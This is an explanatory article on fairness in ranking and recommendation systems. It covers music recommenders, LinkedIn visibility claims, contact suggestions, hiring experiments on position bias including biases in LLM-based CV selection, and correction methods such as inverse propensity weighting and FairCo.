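Each round of the simulation may have added very little to the algorithm's existing data, which would weaken the feedback loop even though listeners accepted every recommendation. Last.fm users in the larger dataset that Ferraro and colleagues used average more than 8,000 recorded plays. If each recommendation counted as one play, 20 rounds would add only 200 per user. The loop could be stronger on a service that gives more weight to recent listening.

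Music from smaller countries did lose exposure in a similar simulation. *Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and Walder, 2024) used another set of Last.fm histories to track the share of music from each listener's own country. Most of the algorithms tested reduced that share. In the long run, listeners from countries with little music in the data, such as Finland, were affected most.

Some algorithms kept the average share of local music close to what listeners usually play but still gave people in particular countries too much or too little. For example, if Finns get ten percentage points less local music than they usually play and an equal number of Americans get ten points more, the average doesn't change. Finnish musicians would still lose listeners at home, and American musicians would gain them.

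The results for gender and country may differ because an algorithm that learns from similar listeners has plenty of data about people who like women singers, who live everywhere, but much less about people who like Finnish bands. The music those fans share with other listeners is mostly American. The simulations didn't test this explanation.

### Did women on LinkedIn gain views by posing as men?

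In late 2025, many women on LinkedIn reported that their posts reached more people after they presented themselves as men. Fortune (2025) describes three cases. Lucy Ferguson changed her first name to Luke for 24 hours and said views of her content rose 818% compared with the previous seven days. Rosie Taylor changed only her gender setting and reported reaching 220% more people. Cass Cooper's visibility fell, which she attributed to now appearing to be a Black man. GlobeSt's *Women rethink how to be seen on LinkedIn* (2026) reports that other women of colour saw no improvement or a drop after trying to appear as white men.

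LinkedIn replied that its systems use hundreds of signals but not demographic information. According to The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, the company said that age, race and gender do not affect how visible a post or profile is in the feed.

The women's tests can't settle the question, mainly because they compare one week with another. AFP reports that one of its journalists switched her setting to male and saw thousands more views than in the week before. But a single popular post can multiply a week's views. Suppose one week in 100 brings three times as many views as the week before, for reasons unrelated to gender. If 2,000 women try the switch, about 20 would see their views triple by chance. Those 20 are more likely to post about the experiment than the women who saw no change, and a post about a surprising result may itself attract many readers.

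Many women also changed several things at once. Megan Cornish's views rose by 399%, according to The Independent, but she had changed her pronouns and reworded her posts, so it is impossible to separate the effect of gender from that of writing style in her case.

The trend grew out of a test in which Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans asked two men to post exactly what they posted, at the same moment. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, yet The Independent reports that the men had much higher engagement and reach. Because the test controlled for content and timing, it is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it involves only four people with different networks. Many of the women's followers might rarely open the site, or the men's might be unusually active.

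LinkedIn's reply doesn't settle the question either, because a feed can disadvantage women without using gender. Suppose a platform first shows each post to 1,000 people, then shows it more widely if at least 45 click. If readers are 20% less likely to click on a post by a woman, a post that would get 50 clicks under a man's name gets 40 under hers, so only his is shown more widely. The women's reports and the company's statement would then both be true. Reader bias wouldn't explain Taylor's result if other users can't see the gender setting. In that case, either the system responded to the setting, directly or indirectly, or her reach happened to rise that week.

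Gender could also affect the ranking through writing style. *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a newer model, Profile Relevance, which selects posts from people a user doesn't follow. It uses embeddings from a large language model, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If those texts include pronouns or typically female wording, the model could pick up gender indirectly, as the French job recommender could. If the new model wasn't yet in use a year earlier, it can't explain the reports from that time, but it could make such indirect effects more important because a post's reach would depend less on the author's followers.

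A better test would recruit several hundred users and randomly choose some of them to change their gender setting on the same day, while the rest kept theirs. All of them would write their posts beforehand and keep the test secret. LinkedIn could also count how many people each post reached before anyone had reacted to it. A difference in those early counts would come from the ranking system, but a difference that appeared only later could come from readers. As with the Facebook job adverts, an early difference might still reflect what the system had learned from clicks on older posts.

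### Who gets suggested as a new contact?

Social networks also recommend people, often those your contacts already follow. People tend to connect with others from their own group (homophily), and these recommendations build on those connections. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that network structure is not neutral, and that algorithms working on it can concentrate visibility and push communities at the edge further out.

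A small example shows that suggestions can either raise or lower a minority's exposure. Suppose 20% of users belong to a minority and everyone follows the same number of accounts. To make a suggestion, the site randomly picks an account you follow, then randomly picks an account that person follows. The table shows the minority's share of all follows and of all suggestions for three patterns of behaviour.

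| Majority's follows that go to the majority | Minority's follows that go to the minority | Minority's share of follows | Minority's share of suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 8% | 6% |
| 90% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 80% | 32% | 39% |

In the first row, the majority strongly prefers its own group, while the minority follows people in proportion to their numbers. A majority user reaches a minority account in two steps with probability 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 5.8%. For a minority user, the probability is 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 8%. The average over all users is 6.2%. A share proportional to its numbers would give the minority 20% of the attention. Preference reduces this to 8%, and the suggestions reduce it further to 6.2%. If people kept acting on such suggestions, the minority's share of follows would level off at about 5.9%, so most of the loss comes from the original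 preference.

In the third row, the majority is indifferent and the minority strongly prefers its own members. The minority then gets more than its share of follows, and the suggestions add to this advantage. Over many rounds, its share would rise towards 50%. A minority's visibility therefore depends on how strongly it favours its own members compared with how strongly the majority does.

In the second row, minority accounts make up 20% of suggestions overall, which looks fair, but they make up 15% of the suggestions that majority users get and 40% of those that minority users get. These suggestions are still more mixed than the accounts people already follow, where the minority shares are 10% and 60%. If most job openings or other opportunities are with the majority, the minority's 15% share of suggestions to majority users matters more to the minority than its 20% share overall.

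Sorting would make that figure worse. For a majority user in the second row, the average majority account is about 42% more likely to be suggested than the average minority account. Random suggestions preserve that difference, but a site that always puts the accounts with the most shared contacts first would magnify it, just as a sorted list of applicants magnifies a small difference in relevance.

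## Does a higher rank lead to being shortlisted or hired?

People choosing from a list pick candidates near the top more often. But equal exposure doesn't reliably give two groups equal chances of being shortlisted, because employers may look at both groups equally often and still choose one less often. Most of the evidence comes from simulated hiring, which shows who gets picked but not who gets the job.

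### Shortlisting European and non-European candidates

Fabris, Rus and colleagues, in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (published online in December 2025), ran an experiment with 142 crowdworkers living in Europe to test how exposure affects shortlisting. Each worker chose one or three candidates from a list of 10 or 20 for each of ten jobs, such as driver, paediatric nurse and frontend developer. Half the candidates had European names, and the rest had names from countries such as Morocco, India and Nigeria. The researchers designed the two groups' profiles to be equally good. Other crowdworkers then rated each candidate's fitness for the job without seeing names, employers or universities.

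Participants saw lists in three different orders. The fitness order followed the ratings. In the discriminatory order, the next candidate came from the European group with a probability of 0.8, and in the positive-action order, the next candidate came from the non-European group with the same probability. Within each group, candidates with higher ratings still came first.

The study reports more than 10,000 shortlisting outcomes, which must include candidates whom participants saw but didn't choose. If 142 participants each filled ten jobs and chose two candidates per job on average, they made only about 2,800 choices.

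If neither order nor quality mattered, half of all picks would come from the lower half of the list. The actual share was much smaller in every condition.

| Condition | Share of picks from the lower half |
|---|---|
| Applicants' fitness varied widely | 18% |
| Applicants' fitness varied little | 31% |
| Short summaries, with details behind a click | 22% |
| Full profiles | 27% |
| 20 candidates | 23% |
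| 10 candidates | 26% |
| One person to choose | 23% |
| Three people to choose | 26% |

The difference between 18% and 31% is the largest in the table, but it doesn't measure position bias alone. None of the orders was random, so the lower half usually contained weaker candidates. When candidates' fitness varies widely, even a careful reader with no position bias would choose few people from the lower half.

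The comparison between summaries and full profiles is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how good the candidates were. Participants chose lower-ranked people more often when they could see full profiles without clicking. Fabris and colleagues had expected the opposite, that full profiles would strengthen position bias by making the page longer. Telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates made no clear difference.

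### When the order favoured one group

The researchers measured the gap in outcomes as

disparity = (European shortlisting rate − non-European shortlisting rate) ÷ the higher of the two rates

If participants shortlist 20% of the Europeans and 15% of the non-Europeans, the disparity is (0.20 − 0.15) ÷ 0.20 = 0.25. Zero means equal rates, and a negative figure means non-Europeans were shortlisted at a higher rate.

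The researchers also split the combinations of job and interface in half by how high in the ranking people's choices were. The paper's description of this split contradicts its formula, but the results only make sense if "high position bias" means choices nearer the top.

| Order | All combinations | Strong position bias | Weak position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
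| Fitness | 0.12 | 0.19 | – |
| Positive action | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The fitness order gave the two groups nearly equal exposure, yet participants were 12% less likely to shortlist a non-European than a European. Where position bias was strong, they were 19% less likely.

The discriminatory and positive-action orders were mirror images, so they gave opposite advantages in exposure. But putting non-Europeans at the top only made their outcomes equal to those of Europeans. If outcomes had followed exposure, a disparity of 0.41 under one order would have meant −0.41 under the other.

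Most of this asymmetry could come from the preference for Europeans already present under the fitness order. Where position bias was strong, non-Europeans had 81% of the Europeans' chance of being shortlisted under that order and 59% under the discriminatory one, a drop of 27%. If positive action had reversed that effect exactly, it would have raised the figure from 81% to 111%, a disparity of −0.10, but it raised the figure only to 98%. The gap between 111% and 98% suggests that a high place helped non-Europeans less than a low place harmed them, though with so few choices in each condition, it could also be due to chance.

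Fabris and colleagues explain the asymmetry by how people ration their attention. Suppose a participant studies a profile only if she sees at a glance that it is near the top or that the candidate has a familiar background. In the discriminatory order, Europeans meet both conditions and non-Europeans meet neither, so she studies only Europeans. In the positive-action order, non-Europeans are near the top and Europeans have a familiar background, so she studies both groups. If she has time to study everyone, the order makes little difference, which fits the results where position bias was weak. The researchers inferred attention from people's choices and a standard browsing model, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

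Names alone didn't seem to disadvantage candidates. Participants shortlisted 18% of the non-Europeans who had studied and worked in Europe, compared with 17% of the Europeans. But they shortlisted only 12% of recent migrants, whose profiles listed foreign employers and universities and described the same experience in less common words.

Some of that gap may come from the profiles' wording. The crowdworkers who rated profiles without names or organisations gave recent migrants an average of 3.04 out of 5 and Europeans 3.26, although the researchers had meant the two groups' profiles to be equal. Unfamiliar job titles could therefore lower a candidate's rank and also make employers who read the profile less likely to choose her.

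### What recruiters said

Fabris and colleagues also asked 12 recruiters to think aloud while choosing candidates. Their experience ranged from five or fewer recruitments to more than 1,000. Most read from the top down. Some judged everyone else against the first strong candidate they found, which could give people near the top an advantage even when a recruiter reads the whole list.

Four of the recruiters said neither rank nor demographic information would affect their choice. But after the researchers showed the group a discriminatory list and a positive-action list, five said candidates at the top would get a closer look because recruiters have little time. One thought that recruiters given the positive-action list might keep scrolling until they found someone from Europe. If they do, a low rank would hurt Europeans less than non-Europeans.

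Four recruiters would look for people who already lived near the job, partly because relocation is expensive and risky. That could lead them to pass over a recent migrant, even one ranked first. Most recruiters also guessed wrongly how the list was sorted, and a common guess was years of experience. A recruiter who believes the list is sorted by experience may stop early because she expects candidates further down to have less of it.

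The crowdworkers may judge CVs differently from professional recruiters, who have to satisfy an employer. The interviews with recruiters only partly address this, because the researchers found some interviewees through their own professional networks, and some may have had anti-discrimination training.

### Choosing workers on TaskRabbit

An earlier experiment tested gender, which Fabris and colleagues did not. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, recruited 1,079 people in the United States and showed them real TaskRabbit workers under invented names. Participants ranked their top four choices for each of three jobs: helping someone move house, staffing an event and shopping. Each list showed seven men and three women on one page, so nobody had to scroll.

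Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own order, and some saw a random one. Others saw a list the researchers had balanced with DetGreedy, LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithm, which put women in places 2, 4 and 6. On the logarithmic curve, those places give the average woman 6% more exposure than the average man.

| Women's share of choices | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|---|
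| Moving, first choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving, all four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing, first choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing, all four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping, first choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping, all four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Rank had its largest effect on first choices. After adjusting for gender, job, reviews, reliability and completed tasks, a worker about three places lower had roughly half the odds of being someone's first choice, but only 20% lower odds of being among that person's four choices. DetGreedy therefore matters most when an employer hires one person. For moving and shopping jobs, ranking workers randomly produced most of DetGreedy's gain across all four choices.

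These gains are probably larger than usual. The researchers picked lists in which most of the women were in the bottom half, which left plenty of room for improvement. They also told participants that the algorithm had more information about the workers than the page showed, which encouraged them to trust the order.

### When fair ranking failed to help

The overall averages combine three very different sets of workers. The table shows how women's share of all four choices changed when DetGreedy's ranking replaced TaskRabbit's.

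| Women's experience compared with men's | Moving | Event staffing | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 16.5% → 18.4% | 18.4% → 22.9% | 19.7% → 25.8% |
| More | 41.4% → 45.5% | 49.2% → 46.9% | 46.7% → 48.7% |
| Similar, with few completed tasks on either side | 11.9% → 21.6% | 22.1% → 27.5% | 19.0% → 24.1% |

DetGreedy didn't help the more experienced women in event staffing. They already received nearly half of the choices under TaskRabbit's order, even though it put them in places 6, 8 and 10. Some participants may have been aiming for two men and two women, in which case ranking the women higher would not have increased their share. In a sample of 100 longer comments, about one in eight people said they had tried to balance the genders. A few had chosen people from the bottom of the ranking to give inexperienced workers a chance, or favoured one gender for one job and made up for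 it in another.

A higher rank also helped little when women seeking moving jobs had completed far fewer tasks than the men. Their share rose by only 1.9 percentage points, since participants could see this gap in experience.

DetGreedy reduced women's disadvantage in moving jobs but did not remove it. Across all four choices, women's share rose by 5.2 points for moving, compared with 4.4 for shopping and 2.5 for event staffing, but it remained lowest for moving. Yet Sühr and colleagues give moving as their example when they conclude that fair ranking works less well where employers have a persistent gender preference.

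The clearest evidence of a gender preference comes from lists in which the researchers swapped every worker's gender. This gave three men the women's ranks and work records, so any difference in how often participants chose them had to come from gender or chance. With DetGreedy, the men got a larger share of the choices than the women for moving (30.9% compared with 28.5%), but a smaller share for event staffing (27.6% compared with 32.4%) and shopping (28.7% compared with 32.9%).

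The difference was larger among the least experienced workers in moving, where men received 23.3% of the choices and women with the same records received 18.4%. Giving men and women the same ranking positions would not have closed this gap.

### Evidence from real recruiters

LinkedIn's 2018 trial of DetGreedy could have shown how rank affects recruiters' choices, but Sühr and colleagues point out that the published analysis covers business results, not outcomes for men and women. We therefore don't know whether women received more of the recruiters' messages.

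At Jobindex, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* recorded which candidates recruiters viewed and contacted. On the AI's list, women were 0.650 times as likely as men to be viewed and 0.791 times as likely to be contacted. In recruiters' own later searches, the ratios were 0.754 and 0.876. Among candidates whom recruiters viewed, women were therefore more likely than men to be contacted, by 22% on the AI's list and 16% in the later searches.

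Here the later decision narrowed the gap, perhaps partly because Jobindex hides names, while the participants in both experiments could see them.

The Jobindex study doesn't estimate the effect of rank itself, because the AI's list always put the candidates it rated as the best matches first. Being contacted also doesn't mean being hired. Only about 15% of the candidates whom recruiters contacted replied positively, 71% didn't reply, and Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired.

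There is even less evidence on how a vacancy's rank affects applications. The Chinese job-board audit provides none, because its fictitious job seekers applied to every vacancy in the top ten. Rank may affect job seekers less than it affects an employer choosing one person, because a job seeker can apply to many vacancies without choosing between them, but she still has to scroll far enough to see each one.

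### When a language model reads the list

Employers can also ask a language model to choose among CVs. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) distinguishes the model's position bias from that of people browsing a list. A person may never scroll to the tenth CV, while a model receives all ten in its prompt, but its choice can still depend on their order.

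*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that the order in which candidates were listed strongly affected the choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers set up the choices so that each model would pick a particular candidate about half the time, but the order of the list often led GPT-4 to pick that candidate almost every time or almost never.

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 language models pairs of CVs for 70 occupations. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one models significantly favoured the first candidate, and the other, a reasoning model from Google, favoured the second. The models also chose women 56.9% of the time, so order had a larger effect than gender.

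The preferred position isn't the same in every study. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, tested three small models on CVs of four quality levels. The models tended to choose the first candidate listed when both were strong and the second when both were weaker. Among three CVs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the middle one at three of the four quality levels. Yin and colleagues know of no similar preference for the middle in human decisions.

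The pairs in both studies were closely matched, which gives order more influence. But order can also make a model choose the weaker candidate. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit from November, found that all four models tested chose the stronger CV significantly more often when it came second. When the stronger CV came first, two of the models chose the weaker one more than half the time.

Yin and colleagues use a simple example to show how position bias can hide a difference in a model's scores. Suppose a model scores one candidate at 5.0 and another at 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. Whichever candidate is listed first then wins, by 5.2 to 5.1 or by 5.3 to 5.0. An employer who runs the comparison once in each order gets a tie, even though the model scores one candidate higher.

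The researchers uncovered such preferences by raising the model's temperature, which makes its answers more random, and repeating the question many times. The model then chose the stronger candidate more often overall. One model that had seemed to choose by position alone was 1.5 times as likely to choose one CV as the other.

Models also respond to the labels on a list. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Du and Liu warn that models may neglect the middle of longer lists, as earlier research found when models read many long documents, so the tenth of ten candidates might do better than the fifth.

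Results are usually sorted by relevance on the assumption that higher places get more attention. That assumption fails if a model favours the last CV in the list, and an employer might then be better off with the strongest candidate at the bottom.

A model's order bias can also pass on an existing gap between groups. In pairs of one man and one woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in the position it favoured 92.8% of the time, almost as often as when both candidates had the same gender. Suppose a site lists a man above an equally good woman in 60% of pairs, and a model with no gender bias then chooses between them. If the model chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, Rozado's average, it would choose the man in 53% of pairs (0.6 × 0.635 + 0.4 × 0.365). If its position bias were as strong as GPT-4o-mini's, it would choose him in 59% of pairs if it favoured the first position, but in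 only 41% if it favoured the second.

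## Which corrections stop the loop or narrow the gap?

A site can correct its estimates of relevance, or it can change how it turns those estimates into positions. Correcting the estimates stops the site from treating clicks caused by a high position as evidence of relevance, but sorting by the corrected estimates still turns small differences in relevance into larger differences in exposure. Changing how positions are assigned narrows the exposure gap directly, and the results often remain nearly as useful to searchers. Neither correction guarantees that two groups get equal contacts or income.

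### Weighting clicks by position

Take the two groups of accountants who all have a relevance of 0.5. Group A is always in position 1 and gets clicks in 50% of searches, while group B is always in position 2 and gets them in 31.5%. Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the examination probability of the position it came from:

group A: 0.50 ÷ 1.00 = 0.5

group B: 0.315 ÷ 0.63 = 0.5

The 37% difference disappears. For a candidate who moves around the list, the estimate after T searches is

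estimated relevance = (1/T) × sum over searches of (click ÷ v(position))

where a click counts as 1 and no click as 0. When she is in position j, she gets a click with probability v(j) × relevance, and that click counts as 1 ÷ v(j). On average, the search therefore adds v(j) × relevance ÷ v(j), which is her relevance. Suppose she spends 60 searches in position 2 and 40 in position 4. She can expect 18.9 clicks from the first 60 and 8.6 from the other 40. The weights turn these into 30 and 20, or 50 out of 100.

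Morik and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average no matter how the site chose the positions, so the method still works when earlier clicks determined the order. They used the same weights to train a neural network that ranked 100 films for individual viewers. Its rankings came close to those of a network trained on the viewers' true preferences, which a real site can't observe. Training a recruiting model this way should not lead it to give lower scores to profiles that mention a women's college merely because earlier women had stood lower in the list.

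The correction makes relevance estimates noisier for people near the bottom of the ranking, because their estimates are based on a few heavily weighted clicks. To estimate a relevance of 0.5 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, a site needs about 380 searches for someone in position 1. For someone in position 50, it needs about 4,000 on the logarithmic curve and about 38,000 on the 1/j curve.

### Measuring how far people look

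The weights are only as accurate as the site's estimates of v, and the site can't get those from its ordinary click rates. Suppose the candidate in position 1 has a relevance of 0.6 and the one in position 2 has a relevance of 0.4. If their click rates are 0.60 and 0.25, a site that compared only those rates would estimate that position 2 is worth 42% of position 1. The true figure is 63%, and the rest of the gap in click rates is due to the second candidate's lower relevance. A site that used 42% would overcorrect and conclude that the two candidates were equally relevant.

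Swapping the two candidates in some searches separates the effect of position from relevance. Their click rates are 0.60 and 0.40 in position 1, and 0.38 and 0.25 in position 2. The rates add up to 1.00 for position 1 and 0.63 for position 2. Both sums include both candidates, so dividing the second by the first cancels their relevance and gives v(2)/v(1) = 0.63.

*Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes an experiment with real customers at Thumbtack, a site for hiring plumbers, wedding planners and other professionals. For half of its traffic, the site picked one of 11 pairs of positions in each search and swapped the two professionals in them. Ten of the pairs were neighbours, from positions 1 and 2 down to positions 10 and 11, and the last was positions 11 and 19. Multiplying the ratios between paired positions gave the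 value of each position relative to the top.

Thumbtack chose small swaps over a fully random order partly because customers might notice a random list and stop trusting it, which would change the behaviour the company wanted to measure. With the swaps, the share of visitors who contacted anyone fell by 0.47%, a drop that could be due to chance. Attention fell steeply over the first few positions and hardly at all between positions 11 and 19. Position 10, at the bottom of the first page, did slightly better than position 9.

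The effect of position was much smaller than Thumbtack had estimated from its older, unrandomised data. The company had therefore been giving too much credit to professionals low in the list. When it used the new estimates to adjust each professional's past contact rate, 1.6% more visitors contacted someone. A later model trained with inverse propensity weighting added another 0.7%, though that gain could more easily be due to chance. Both new versions included other changes, so the correction may not account for all of the improvement. Demsyn-Jones reports no figures on how exposure changed for different groups of professionals.

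A site that already tests new ranking formulas can also compare how the same item performs when different formulas put it in different positions, so it doesn't have to swap items deliberately. Adding position as a variable in a statistical model is riskier, because the estimated effect of position may include an advantage that really comes from some unmeasured quality of the people near the top.

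### Where the weighting breaks down

Inverse propensity weighting can't estimate the relevance of a candidate nobody sees. If v, the probability that an employer sees her, is zero, she gets no clicks and the formula divides zero by zero. If v is very small, the estimate is unreliable. Suppose one employer in 1,000 scrolls down to a candidate with a relevance of 0.5. After 100 searches, there is a 95% chance that her estimate is still zero. If she gets one click in those searches, it counts as 1,000 clicks and her estimate rises to 10, even though the maximum relevance is 1.

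The method also assumes that position doesn't affect clicks once an employer has looked at a candidate. Suppose employers trust the top result so much that they click 30% of the unsuitable candidates they see there, as well as all the suitable ones. A candidate with relevance 0.5 then gets a click rate of 0.65 in position 1 and 0.315 in position 2. One with relevance 0.2 gets 0.44 and 0.126. The stronger candidate's click rate in position 2 is 48% of her rate in position 1, but the weaker candidate's is only 29%, so no single weight is right for both. If the site uses 48%, the weaker candidate appears to have a relevance of 0.44 in position 1 and 0.26 in position 2, so she keeps some of the advantage of being first even after the correction.

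Thumbtack may have seen a similar effect. Even in searches where visitors had scrolled past at least ten professionals, contact rates fell more sharply with position than the company's estimate of quality did. Visitors may have trusted the order or scrolled past people without reading about them. But in Thumbtack's later tests, a ranking model that allowed for trust did not replace the simpler one.

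Nor does the weighting remove the effect of prejudiced clicks, since it corrects only for position.

### Better estimates, nearly the same gap

In the news simulation by Morik and colleagues, correcting the estimates removed the estimation error but made the rankings only marginally fairer. Yang and Ai (2021) reran the simulation in *Maximizing Marginal Fairness for Dynamic Learning to Rank* and measured unfairness as the difference between the two political sides in exposure per unit of relevance. After 6,000 visitors, unfairness was 0.174 with raw click counts and 0.136 with corrected clicks, a reduction of 22%.

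How much the correction helps depends on what caused the gap. Suppose six applicants are equally relevant, but a model has ranked the three women last because earlier women got fewer clicks in low positions. The women's exposure is 45% below the men's. Corrected clicks make all six scores roughly equal again, and small random errors then decide the order, so the gap averages out over many searches. But if the men are slightly more relevant, as in the original example, accurate estimates still rank the women last and give them 45% less exposure.

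### Rotating the order

To narrow that gap, a site has to stop showing the same sorted list every time. Singh and Joachims describe a way to find the best mixture of orders. Write P(i, j) for the probability that candidate i appears in position j. The site looks for the probabilities that maximise

sum over i and j of relevance(i) × P(i, j) × v(j)

which is the expected number of suitable people an employer comes across. Each candidate's probabilities must add up to 1, and so must each position's. The site then adds its chosen fairness rule as another equation, such as equal average exposure for men and women. Every term is an unknown probability multiplied by a known number, so standard linear programming software can find the best solution.

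For example, a search might return two accountants, a man with relevance 0.80 and a woman with relevance 0.79. The first position gets 1.00 unit of exposure and the second gets 0.63, for a total of 1.63. Under the proportional rule, the man should get 0.80 ÷ 1.59 of that total, or an average of 0.82 units per search, so he has to be first in 51% of searches. The employer would come across 0.14% fewer suitable people than if the man were always first.

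For longer lists, the software returns a table of probabilities, which the site has to turn into lists. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that every such table can be produced by mixing fixed orders, and six applicants never require more than 26 orders. The site picks one of these orders at random for each search. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the choice to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same order.

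The rule equalises exposure between groups but not within them. The most relevant woman can still get far more exposure than the least relevant, even if their relevance differs by only 0.02. A site could treat each person as a group of one, but the calculation is already large, with 160,000 unknown probabilities for a search that matches 400 profiles.

### FairCo, a running correction

Morik and colleagues designed a cheaper method called FairCo, which works like a thermostat. It keeps track of how much exposure each group has had and raises the scores of any group that has fallen behind:

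ranking score = estimated relevance + λ × shortfall

A group's shortfall is how far its exposure per unit of relevance falls below that of the best-served group, added up over all searches so far. The site chooses λ, which controls how strongly it reacts to the shortfall.

In the first search for the six applicants, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and their average relevance is 0.79, a ratio of 0.90. The women's ratio is 0.39 ÷ 0.76 = 0.51. Their shortfall is therefore 0.38, and with λ at 0.01, each woman's score rises by 0.0038. The order stays the same, because the best woman now has 0.774 and the weakest man has 0.780. But the shortfall keeps growing until the increase is large enough to change the order. The table shows this process, assuming the site knows everyone's relevance.

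| Search | Added to each woman's score | Order (M = man, W = woman) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 to 0.008 | M M M W W W |
| 4 to 6 | 0.012 to 0.018 | M M W M W W |
| 7 to 12 | 0.021 to 0.030 | M W M W M W |
| 13 onwards | About 0.03 | W M W M W M or M W M W M W |

From the thirteenth search on, a woman comes first about 43% of the time. The total shortfall stops growing at around 3, so the average per search keeps shrinking, from about 0.26 after 12 searches to 0.003 after 1,000. Morik and colleagues prove that the average shrinks in this way for any λ above zero, however unfair the earlier rankings were. The proof assumes that the site's relevance targets stay fixed and that moving a group to the top reduces its shortfall.

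A larger λ works faster but less smoothly. With λ at 0.1, a woman would come first in the second search. With λ at 1, the list would swing between putting all three men first and all three women first. The researchers used 0.01 throughout their main experiments.

The slow start matters for a rare search. If only five employers look for this kind of engineer in a year, the women will end the year with about a quarter less exposure than they should have under the proportional rule, and none will have appeared in the first two places. A site could add up the shortfall across similar searches, but then extra exposure in one job would offset a deficit in another, which does little to help a woman who does only one of those jobs.

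### Fair overall, unfair in the top ten

Yang and Ai compared FairCo and linear programming with their own method, Maximal Marginal Fairness (MMF). MMF fills the list from the top. For each place, it picks either the most relevant remaining item or the most relevant remaining item from the group with the least exposure relative to its relevance. The site sets how often it does each. The table shows unfairness for the simulated news page and for 100 films from five studios, with a separate figure for the first ten places.

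| Method | News, whole list | News, first ten | Films, whole list | Films, first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw click counts | 0.174 | 0.293 | 0.265 | 0.111 |
| Corrected clicks only | 0.136 | 0.242 | 0.232 | 0.042 |
| FairCo | 0.015 | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.234 |
| Linear programming | 0.010 | 0.065 | – | – |
| MMF | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.312 | 0.016 |

For the films, FairCo cut unfairness over the whole list by 91% compared with corrected clicks alone, but made the first ten places more than five times as unfair. This is possible because the logarithmic curve assigns so much exposure to lower positions that the first ten places in a list of 100 hold only 22% of the total. A method that balances total exposure can therefore give one studio too little at the top and make up for it in positions that few people may reach. MMF, by contrast, made the top ten fair but left the whole list less fair than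 with no exposure control.

A recruiting site with 400 matches would face the same choice. If most employers stop after ten profiles, the top-ten figure better reflects what candidates experience. A measured position curve would also help, since FairCo can only balance exposure as the site defines it.

The effect on ranking quality was small. For the news page, FairCo lowered the standard quality score over the whole list by 0.4% compared with sorting by corrected clicks, and linear programming lowered it by 2%. For the films, FairCo lowered it by 2.4% overall and by 3.1% in the first ten places. The news articles had similar relevance, so moving them lowered quality only a little. As with the six applicants, quality falls more when the groups differ more in relevance.

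Both FairCo and linear programming adjust exposure to meet whatever target the site sets. If prejudiced clicks make women's relevance look 20% lower than it is, FairCo will steadily give women 20% less exposure and show no shortfall. An equal-exposure rule avoids this error because it doesn't take relevance into account, even when the groups really do differ in relevance.

### Giving newcomers a trial

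Someone who starts near the bottom may never collect enough clicks to show how good she is. Thumbtack's swaps wouldn't help her much, because they mostly exchange neighbours near the top. She needs exploration, where the site sometimes shows people whose relevance is still uncertain.

A site can build exploration into the score by adding a bonus for uncertainty. The ranking method in Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, adds

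√(R × (1 − R) ÷ (looks so far + 1))

where R is the estimated relevance. A new accountant with an estimate of 0.5 and no looks gets a bonus of 0.5, for a total score of 1.0. She ranks above a veteran whose estimate of 0.9 rests on 1,000 looks and who gets a bonus of 0.01. If her estimate stays at 0.5, her bonus falls to 0.35 after a single look, and the veteran moves back above her. Li and colleagues use the bonus only when ranking for the searcher's benefit. It doesn't count towards a person's fair share, so being unknown earns her a trial but no lasting claim to exposure.

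Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, propose a more structured trial for a new platform. In their model, everyone agrees on which content creators are better, and a user follows a creator only if that creator is better than everyone she already follows. The platform suggests one creator at a time, usually with a probability proportional to the creator's follower count. The researchers call the result fair to the third-best creator, for example, if she ends up third or higher in followers.

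The order in which a user sees two creators affects whom she follows. A user who sees the worse one first follows both, while a user who sees the better one first follows only that one. The platform therefore divides users into equal groups, one for every ordered pair of creators, so one group sees Anna and then Ben while another sees Ben and then Anna. With 100 creators, there are 9,900 ordered pairs, so 49,500 users make groups of five. After two suggestions per user, the best creator has 990 followers, the second-best has 985 and the worst has 495. Ranking the creators by followers now puts them in exact order of quality, so the platform can go back to recommending by popularity.

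In 20,000 simulated runs of each method, every creator got a fair result at least 80% of the time after the pairwise trial. Without the trial, the worst-affected creator got one 57% of the time with popularity-based suggestions and 58% with random ones, so random exploration was hardly any fairer. The trial didn't leave users with worse creators.

The correction lost its benefit when it was introduced late. To test this, the researchers loaded real film-rating histories into the model before running the trial. The correction's advantage disappeared once they had loaded about 5% of the data, and with more, popularity-based suggestions gave fairer results. If every user already follows the best and third-best creators, no suggestion can help the second-best, because under the model's rules nobody would follow her.

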